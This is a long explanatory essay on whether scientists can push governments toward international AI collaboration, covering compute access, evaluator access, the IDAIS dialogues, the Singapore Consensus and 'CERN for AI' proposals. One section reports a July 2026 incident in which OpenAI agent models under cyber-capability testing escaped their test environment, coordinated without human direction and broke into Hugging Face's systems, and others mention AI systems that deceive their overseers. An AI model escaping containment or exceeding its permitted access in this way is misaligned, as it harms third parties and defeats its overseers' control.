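# Can scientists steer AI towards international collaboration? Support, precedents and obstacles

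## AI resources, the scientific community and what collaboration would mean

International collaboration on artificial intelligence (AI) means that researchers, companies and governments from different countries share resources for AI research or follow common rules for it. Examples include a jointly written report on risks and a jointly owned laboratory. The subject is contentious because so few organisations have the resources. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes the chip clusters behind the most capable models as available to "only a handful of firms and states".

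Many scientists want decisions about such machinery to be made jointly. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarises a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Bengio argued that societies must manage advanced AI as a global public good and not leave it solely to market forces or rivalry between states. Whether scientists can bring that about depends a good deal on what resources they hold themselves and whom they work for.

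### Compute, data, models and people

AI resources are the compute, data, trained models and skilled people that developers and researchers need to build and study advanced AI. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached at the time, requires large amounts of each, though at different stages.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Developers need a lot of it for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running a model also takes compute, and recent "reasoning" models need more for each use because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. A laboratory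 that received such a model for free would still have to pay to run it.

Data are the examples a model learns from, mostly text and images from across the internet. Workers collect them, remove duplicates and filter the rest. Filtering is an early chance to make a model safer, because workers can take out examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in the training data.

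A trained model is itself a resource. It consists largely of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and study its internal workings. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights and sell access through an interface. A strong model also helps people make other models. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and some have got good results with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation is cheap but requires an existing teacher, so it spreads capability without directly advancing the frontier.

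Skilled people matter most in post-training, when staff refine the raw model with worked examples and rewards, test it, and repeat the process. The importance of their knowledge is hard to measure. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding relates to the use of AI in science, suggests that unwritten engineering know-how "travels with people", and cautions against treating compute as the only bottleneck. It offers this only as a plausible reading of its data, because industry researchers may also choose different projects from the start. Companies pay as if the know-how were scarce. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* argues that the same money would do more for science if it were spent on strong shared institutions rather than on individual star researchers.

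The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a collaboration pooled only one of the four resources, its members would still be short of the other three.

### What supporters mean by rational use

Supporters of collaboration use the term "rational use" to mean that people should allocate AI resources by a reasoned, shared judgement of need and risk, rather than by ability to pay or fear of falling behind. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) lists three dangers: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of human control over AI. Sharing models more widely may reduce the concentration of power but make chaos more likely, so the shared judgement would sometimes have to be to withhold them.

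One argument against allocating AI access by price is that scientists could be outbid. In Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 76* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, predicts that if compute stays short, access to the best models will go to the highest bidders. A university team looking for new drugs would then have to bid against banks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), on AI systems that carry out research, warns that the organisations able to afford the most capable systems may determine which scientific questions those systems investigate. Its proposed remedies include public investment and international access programmes.

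Opinions differ on who should do the judging. At present the companies mostly do it, which Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, called "kind of a weird role for a private company to play". Leicht would prefer criteria that any company or public institution could try to meet. Proposals for publicly funded compute are similar. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends priority for public-interest uses, with open eligibility criteria and independent review. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) proposes weighing scientific quality and public missions, and having operators publish how the machines are actually used. Garrido-Merchán goes further, drawing on Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who showed that communities of farmers and fishers had run shared resources for centuries under their own rules. One of her principles is that most of the people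 affected by the rules can take part in changing them, which implies that neither a firm nor a regulator should be the judge.

Even if there were agreement on who should allocate AI resources, the allocator would still have to judge whether applicants could use them, as well as whether they needed them. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told Aventine that a hospital would not know what to do with a model built to find software flaws, however badly its software needed checking. The form of the help also seems to matter. *Open Science, Closed Models* found that papers from projects with public allocations of computing time made more use of open-weight models, and that papers from projects with commercial computing credits made less. These are correlations, and the projects may have differed beforehand, but the findings are a reason not to treat commercial credits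 as equivalent to time on a public machine.

### Who the scientists are

University researchers work largely on public grants, choose their own questions and publish what they find. They set the norms of their disciplines through journals and learned societies, but they have no say in what a company trains or releases.

Company researchers have access to AI resources, but their employers decide what to train, when to release it and who else gets access. Staff can argue, refuse, resign or go public. In July 2026, many went public with an open letter. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, all employed at companies building frontier models. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development but, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, did not yet ask any company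 to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also signed, so at least one signatory has authority over a company's decisions.

Government researchers work for public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and companies routinely show them new models a few weeks before launch. Independent institutes such as METR and Redwood Research do comparable testing. Both groups can examine a model and report on it, but they usually need the developer's consent to see it, and sometimes a government's. Until 11 October 2026, for example, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the British institute early access, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

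### A university group that wants to test a frontier model

Suppose a university group wants to know whether a new frontier model has some dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks. Its researchers are competent, but they didn't build the model. The group can buy access to the public version, but filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may allow too few trials for sound statistics. It must ask the company for any better access.

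*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the group could ask for. Black-box access lets the group send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access opens them fully and lets the group retrain the model. The group would also want enough time and information, such as details of the training data and the company's own test results. Outside testers often get black-box access, little information and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have reasons to limit access, since a tester could leak trade secrets and supervising one takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards used in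 other industries, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, could probably deal with both problems.

The group also needs compute to run its trials, so it applies to a public computing programme or asks a vendor for credits. It may also need a government's permission. On 12 June 2026 the White House barred all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from two of Anthropic's models, and the company responded by cutting off every customer (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). It did so because it had no way to tell foreign users from American ones, according to Aventine. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that outside evaluators will need more access as models grow more sophisticated, at a time when states have begun to treat access as a security matter.

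Ben Swift, of the Australian National University, advises universities to keep a capable open model ready on their own machines. As a fallback, the group could test that model without asking any developer for special access, but the results would be about the open model, not the one the question was about.

### What scientists can do, and what binds anyone to it

Scientists can act on AI in four ways, which differ in how many other people have to agree. The first is to restrain their own work, by declining a project, limiting it or delaying publication. A single laboratory can do this alone, though others may not follow. In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, withheld the full version of a language model called GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it later that year. When a field agrees to temporarily halt one kind of research, the halt is called a moratorium.

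Scientists can agree on standards for how everyone in a field should work. About 60 experts from ten countries did something similar for mathematics in June 2026 with the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI. HUN-REN's *Researchers Unite to Promote Responsible Use of AI* (2026) presents it as a model for other disciplines. Restraint and standards together make up scientific self-governance, in which researchers set and keep limits or rules for their own field, either before a law exists or without one.

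Scientists can advise governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, is a scientific assessment, an official review of the evidence by appointed experts. Its advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. Its authors had full discretion over the content, but governments decide what to do with it.

Finally, scientists can build something together. Garrido-Merchán's example is BigScience, a collaboration that produced an openly licensed language model using publicly granted supercomputers. Research funders have more modest plans. NSERC, the Canadian science funder, describes a joint talent hub and linked scientific data spaces, which a participant called "aspirational and not binding". Joint building needs the most outside support, because someone has to pay for the computers.

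A party can drop a voluntary rule without legal penalty. A binding rule creates a legal obligation through national law or a treaty, although a treaty may have no court or police to enforce it. Most AI safety practice is voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while a few jurisdictions had started to write such practices into law. The accord that six US technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has no formal enforcement mechanism. But legal backing does not help much where the wording is loose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper partly because the code does not specify what that means in practice.

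Ostrom's work complicates the division, because the lasting self-governed communities she studied enforced rules that no state had written. They monitored their members and punished rule-breakers with graduated penalties. A scientific field could in principle do the same by refusing to publish or fund work that breaks its standards, but this would have little effect on a company that needs neither journals nor grants. Some appeals therefore treat voluntary rules as a step towards law. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* outlines one possible path from the organisers of such an appeal, in which nations draft limits, scientists publish standards that others can verify, international forums endorse them, and a binding treaty comes last.

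### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Many of the appeals and reports of late 2026 refer to a July breach of Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how capable several of its models were at cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. The models ran as agents, which could plan and act through software tools with little supervision. They got out of the test environment, coordinated with one another without human direction, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They copied four private code repositories. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the breach on the 21st. OpenAI said that none of its customer data were affected and that the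 test conditions did not reflect its normal production environment.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report acknowledging, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. METR and Redwood Research published a longer analysis the same day. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that it was working with them on a third-party assessment, but according to Fortune (2026) it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in the preceding weeks.

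Researchers disagree about what the incident means. Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations scientific panel that devoted its first brief to the case, said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that it was "not an isolated observation" and raises serious questions about how developers train agents. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since reported autonomous hacking incidents of their own. In October, 463 experts from 34 countries signed an open letter asking developers to cut cyber-capable models off from outside networks by default. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they also proposed an international body to standardise containment and record its failures, with incident reports that would eventually become public. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures,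 not existential risks from AI. Better containment would be sensible on either reading, but researchers disagree about whether it would be enough.

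## The view that scientists can lead governments to common rules

Chinese and Western scientists who worry about advanced AI have repeatedly agreed on what governments should do. Some optimists think this agreement can lead governments to common rules. If scientists from rival countries agree on the same limits, officials can start from rules that neither side wrote to gain an advantage.

The argument begins with the evidence and methods that scientists share across borders. A researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing and another at Berkeley read the same papers and can run the same test on the same open-weight model. If they disagree about what the model can do, they can sometimes settle the question by experiment, an option diplomats seldom have.

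Scientists also tend to notice problems early because they build and test the systems. In July 2025, a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a group of Chinese and Western experts warned that some AI systems already had the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". Their statement appears in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a page from the organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

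The third premise is that experts from rival countries can build trust through unofficial dialogue, in which they don't speak for their governments (diplomats call this track two). A scientist there can admit a weakness or try out an idea, whereas an official who did the same would be starting a negotiation. Supporters often cite the Cold War, when Soviet and Western scientists kept talking at the Pugwash conferences.

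Finally, the view requires governments to adopt what the scientists agree on. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, thinks they already do. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he called the dialogues' statements a "critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's. Zhang helped found the dialogues, so he is not a neutral judge. If he is wrong, the first three premises could all be true and the scientists' agreement would still not lead governments to common rules.

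### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

Political scientists have a theory of when experts succeed in leading governments to common rules. Peter Haas (1992) described networks of specialists called epistemic communities in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Members have recognised expertise and share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. An AI version might consist of people who want to prevent mass harm, believe that untested models could cause it, agree on what a good test looks like, and want governments to require one.

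Haas thought that on complex technical matters, states often don't know what they want, although in many accounts of international politics they do, and they bargain over it. Officials facing an unfamiliar problem ask specialists to explain it, and the explanation shapes what the officials see as their country's interest. The specialists also propose policies and identify points worth negotiating over. If advisers to two governments belong to the same network, both governments hear much the same explanation, and their positions can move closer before negotiations begin.

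The theory implies three conditions. Officials must be uncertain, because otherwise they have no reason to ask for advice. The experts must agree, because officials who hear conflicting advice can pick whichever suits them. The experts also need access to people with power, preferably lasting access through posts in ministries and international secretariats. AI seems to meet the first condition in part. Governments are unsure what future models will do, but a government convinced that it must stay ahead of its rival may feel no uncertainty about what matters most to it.

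It is less clear how much the experts must agree. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American specialists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control, and found that they were split into several factions but had some common ground against shared opponents. This is encouraging for AI researchers, who could press for testing together even if they disagree about the odds of catastrophe.

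The theory has been tested less than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that it had not developed much since 1992 and that most of the research consisted of single case studies, largely about scientists. Scholars who choose one case are likely to choose one where the experts mattered, so such studies can show how experts influence governments but are a poor guide to how often they do.

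### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the clearest attempt to build an epistemic community for AI that spans China and the West. Bengio, Zhang, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua started the series. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the first meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, two of the people involved later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the series.

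The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Participants came from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. One purpose was to inform talks between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The joint statement called for coordinated action on safety research and governance. Bengio and Russell were blunter in remarks published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before they trained a system, and Russell added that those who could not do so should not be allowed to build one. The organisers' accounts mention no separate session with officials, although one signatory worked at the OECD, a group of mostly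 rich countries, and another had run the British government's AI office.

Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined for the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The meeting produced the best-known demand of the series, a set of "red lines" that would prohibit the development of AI systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The signatories included the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but does not name them or mention any promise.

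A prohibition needs some way to tell whether anyone has broken it, and the third meeting, in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, dealt largely with that. The signatories described AI safety as a "global public good", one that benefits every country whoever pays for it. They asked for three things:

- **Emergency preparedness.** States would make agreements and set up authorities in advance so that they could respond jointly to a dangerous development.
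- **Safety assurance.** Developers would have to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.
- **Verification.** Funders would pay for independent research into ways of checking the safety claims of developers and states.

The statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces, also describes how these could fit together. A company would first satisfy its national authority. An international body would set common standards and over time could use verification methods to check that each country was enforcing them. Countries could then make access to their markets conditional on compliance, so a developer that ignored the rules would lose customers abroad. The plan is concrete, but it needs large markets to act together. The visitors on the second day included policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former President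 of Ireland, who can help scientists reach governments but, being out of office, cannot commit a government herself.

The Shanghai meeting, held from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. The signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. They also called for red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate the verification, and more work on systems designed to be safe from the start. They again took their statement to senior Chinese officials, and to executives of Chinese technology companies.

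The latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes it as the fifth. The signatories focused on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. They predicted that within a year groups or individuals with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had had before. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put these in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted identity checks for users of the most dangerous models, early access for people defending computer systems, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

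This message was probably easier for governments to accept. The United States and China can both fear a terrorist group without accusing each other, while a ban on self-improving AI would restrict their own leading companies. But malicious outsiders were only part of the problem, as the Hugging Face breach showed three months later. The London signatories had mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead, whereas the Shanghai group had made it their main concern.

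Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the London statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. In the English version, states are asked to "commit to prevention efforts", while in the Chinese they are asked to commit to working together on prevention. The stakes given at the end are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These differences look like translation errors, and the detailed recommendations largely match, but treaty negotiators would have to settle whether states were promising to act jointly or separately.

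### What the dialogues have changed so far

Developers have already crossed at least one of the Beijing lines by the scientists' own account, and no government stopped them. In 2024 the Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit systems capable of conducting cyberattacks. Two years later, the London signatories, several of whom had also signed in 2024, wrote that some frontier systems could carry out offensive cyber operations that had once taken specialists weeks.

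There is better evidence that the ideas have spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credited the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a Chinese counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, to a group of Chinese policy advocates who had long warned of catastrophic risk. It concluded that ideas about AI safety from abroad can gain acceptance in a different political system without a treaty, but noted a tension between the association's safety work and a national agenda focused on development. The advocates' role resembles the process Haas described, in which experts influence their own government from within. Carnegie had some connection with the dialogues, since its president signed the Venice statement.

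Chinese leaders now use similar language. In July 2026, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by an American institute that campaigns for limits on AI, quoted President Xi Jinping on the need to "forestall loss of control". The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by Jiemian News, includes a call to keep AI under human control. MIRI traces China's willingness to discuss global AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue, so the scientists' meetings may have strengthened an existing interest rather than created one.

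Access to the two governments has also been uneven. IDAIS reports two meetings with senior Chinese officials and none with senior American ones. Scientists can reach Washington in other ways, but Haas's mechanism requires both governments to receive the same advice, and most of the companies the scientists hope to restrain are American.

### The Singapore Consensus

A parallel effort in Singapore made fewer demands on governments and involved more of the industry. On 26 April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met there to agree on the most important problems in AI safety research. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and Zhang, drafted it from existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's safety institute. The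 committee sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times in response to written and in-person comments. The aim was to present points of broad agreement, and this method tends to find them because a committee can soften or drop whatever divides people. Contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers.

The paper divides the research into risk assessment, development and control. If the worry is that a model could help someone attack a power grid, risk assessment would measure how much help the model gives. Development covers ways of building it so that it doesn't help, for example by filtering its training data. Control means watching how people use the model after release and stepping in when something goes wrong. The approach is "defence in depth", which means having several layers of protection because any one may fail.

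Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with 13 countries represented. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. In the power-grid example, this would mean patching the grid's software and planning how to restore supply. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

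Bengio and colleagues mainly argue for cooperation on the grounds that some research is an "area of mutual interest", meaning that developers lose little by sharing it. Examples include agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk and hardware that would let a company, or even a state, prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information. But regulators can ground Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and AI developers face nothing as strong. Bengio and colleagues seem aware of this gap. They concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

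The range of contributors widened between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the Chinese participants came mainly from universities and research institutes. In 2026 staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Competitors in China and the United States were at least willing to discuss the same research agenda. No contributor in either year is listed as affiliated with a US federal agency, though officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union took part in both years.

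### The objection that participants are chosen for agreeing

There is reason to suspect that the organisers mostly invited people who already agreed, which would make this agreement less impressive. Yao, Bengio and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed each of the first four IDAIS statements. Six of the eight people on the 2025 Singapore planning committee had signed at least one, so the two efforts do not independently confirm each other. No signatory of those four statements lists OpenAI, Google or Meta as an employer, and critics such as LeCun did not sign them.

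*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, built up from rigorous evidence over time. A few dozen invited people, however eminent, cannot establish that for AI. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, take the lead. Such a forum would probably include more dissent, but it would also be slower, and the paper acknowledges that evidence and consensus often take time to emerge.

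Supporters can fairly reply that the organisers wanted to know whether concerned scientists in China would sign the same specific demands as concerned scientists in the West. For that they needed participants of different nationalities, which they had, rather than a representative sample. Adler's factions also suggest that a group can be influential without representing everyone in its field. Though only weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believe, the statements are good evidence that scientists worried about extreme risks agree across borders.

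Haas expected an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if events undermined its beliefs about cause and effect, whereas an ordinary pressure group would carry on. Critics can apply a similar test to the London signatories. If small groups have not gained any state-level cyber abilities by about April 2027, critics can check whether the signatories admit this in their next statement.

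### The objection that nobody elected the scientists

Expertise can help establish how likely a model is to aid an attacker, but even a perfectly representative group of scientists couldn't use it to settle how much benefit people should give up to reduce that chance. If governments delayed powerful models as the London signatories propose, approved defenders would get them early and everyone else would wait. Who counts as an approved defender and how long a small hospital should wait are political choices.

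Some scientists have tried to broaden the process. In late September 2024, 21 researchers and policy experts issued the Manhattan Declaration, which sets out ten principles, after a meeting at the United Nations in New York. Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study, co-sponsored it, according to Mila (2024), the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with the need for a shared understanding of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, a wider subject than catastrophe alone. But its authority still came from experts. Some signatories, including Google's James Manyika, had also sat on the UN advisory body that had published its own recommendations a week earlier, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global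 public good”*.

The usual reply is that scientists advise and governments decide. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, Bengio and Nelson have both called for a step between evidence and legislation in which scientists set out options without dictating a choice. The Singapore Consensus also describes itself as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document". The reply answers the objection fairly well for Singapore, but less well for the dialogues, whose signatories recommend bans, delays and trade penalties and have presented them to officials without alternatives.

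Another reply is that the public wants much the same thing. A poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, an American campaign, found that most Trump voters and most Harris voters favoured more oversight. Neither group had a majority for "fast development, minimal regulation" on any issue tested. But the campaigners chose the questions, and wanting oversight at home is different from accepting international rules that foreign scientists helped to write. There is also no comparable test in China, where people cannot vote out a government over its AI policy.

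Researchers could also consult the public before they agree on anything. AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance*, a joint statement from an international research network, calls for deep dialogue with the public as well as with industry and government. But unofficial dialogues depend on privacy. A Chinese scientist may admit a weakness in China's safety testing to 30 colleagues in a closed room, but probably not at a public hearing. Scientists could keep the early talks private and open their draft rules to public comment before taking them to officials. That would take longer, and they might lose some of the agreement they had reached.

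## The view that new institutions are needed: a joint laboratory or an inspectorate

Common rules would need tests, staff and legal powers, which agreement among scientists does not by itself supply. The Venice signatories wanted an international body to set standards but left its design to others. Many of the designs proposed borrow from one of two existing organisations. A joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics centre near Geneva, would pool money, compute and staff from several countries to do AI research. An inspectorate, often called an "IAEA for AI" after the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set limits and check that companies and states stayed within them, but would build no AI itself. There are many other ideas. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new bodies, including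 some meant only to share out the benefits of AI.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken in favour of both a joint laboratory and an inspectorate. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him replying "I think so" and describing his old dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as they neared artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. But the question assumed that the other companies had already agreed, and getting them to agree is the hard part.

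### How CERN works

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, was established by treaty between twelve European states in 1954. Each member pays according to its national income. Under CERN's scale for 2026, members contribute roughly 1.23 billion Swiss francs in total. Germany pays 20.4 per cent of this, or about 252 million francs, and Estonia pays 0.17 per cent, or about 2 million, yet each has one vote on CERN's governing council. Since the treaty obliges members to pay, CERN can plan machines that take decades to build.

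CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, limits it to pure and fundamental research and closely related work. CERN must publish its results or make them generally available, and it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements".

These rules suit particle physics because a discovery like the Higgs boson can't be sold or used in an attack. A frontier model is different, since the same model can help both a physicist and a hacker. CERN's own AI project avoids this problem by staying narrow. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with the French company Mistral to build Flare, a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text. According to Marchandon's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, a CERN official said the work would serve the whole physics community, though neither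 side gave a budget or a date.

### Who founded CERN

People who want scientists to lead on AI often cite CERN's origins. The documents in Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* suggest that governments completed a project scientists had started. They begin with a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a cultural conference in Lausanne in 1949. A resolution of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, followed in 1950. Governments set up a planning council in February 1952 and completed the convention in July 1953.

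Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, put more emphasis on the governments in *The European Commission is playing with words*. By their account, twelve countries saw their best scientists leaving for the United States and realised that none could rival the superpowers on its own.

Seifert gives a third version, with little credit for de Broglie and a great deal for Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had turned down a post in Chicago because of the secrecy around American research. Amaldi's plans reached Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate with good government contacts. Rabi proposed the UNESCO resolution, and Amaldi then toured Europe with Pierre Auger, UNESCO's head of science, to win over ministers and professors. Seifert thinks the US government agreed because a shared laboratory without reactors would tie West Germany to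 its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. His claims about American motives are guesses, as he labels the piece "~propaganda" and describes it as a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research.

Even without those guesses, the story only partly supports the idea that scientists can create such institutions. Physicists proposed the laboratory, designed it and did most of the persuading, but the governments they persuaded had their own reasons to agree, such as keeping their scientists at home. An AI laboratory would need similar sponsors, whose reasons for backing it would affect its purpose.

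### Four purposes under one name

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre. The Simon Institute, a think tank also based in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the phrase, and found that they described very different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts and suggests comparing them with a business strategy tool that examines an organisation's rivals, suppliers, customers, and possible newcomers and substitutes. Most proposals can be sorted by purpose into four groups.

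**Academic access to compute.** *CERN for AI*, from the confederation CLAIRE (now CAIRNE), has called since 2018 for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure. ICAIN, a computing network launched by Switzerland, has also used the CERN analogy. Such a laboratory would let the university group that wanted to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities run more trials, but it would not get the group past a company's filters.

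*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models to work on technical ways to reduce risk. The British think tank Chatham House also thinks a CERN-like safety body would need access to companies' models. Member governments can buy chips, but to get access to the models they would need the developers' consent or a law requiring it.

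Some supporters of a new institution worry about Europe's competitiveness and its dependence on American companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argues that an institute able to build world-leading trustworthy models could win the European Union a market share worth trillions of euros. The centre dismisses earlier plans as too focused on using AI in science.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in a single civilian project that develops AI safely and in the global interest. He says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that he is not totally sure this is the right plan. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, instead proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China.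 It argues that they could feasibly build frontier models together and need to do so to protect their sovereignty. Its contributors include a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government.

These purposes can conflict. Brundage's project is meant to replace much of the competition between developers, whereas a European or bridge-power laboratory would add another competitor. A scientist who signs a letter calling for a "CERN for AI" could be supporting either kind of project.

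### The Centre for Future Generations design

The most detailed plan, *CERN for AI*, belongs to the competitiveness group. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues wrote it for the Centre for Future Generations and estimated that a European laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips, to be competitive by 2026. At the time, the eight supercomputers in the EU's shared network had about 32,000 AI chips in total, many from older generations.

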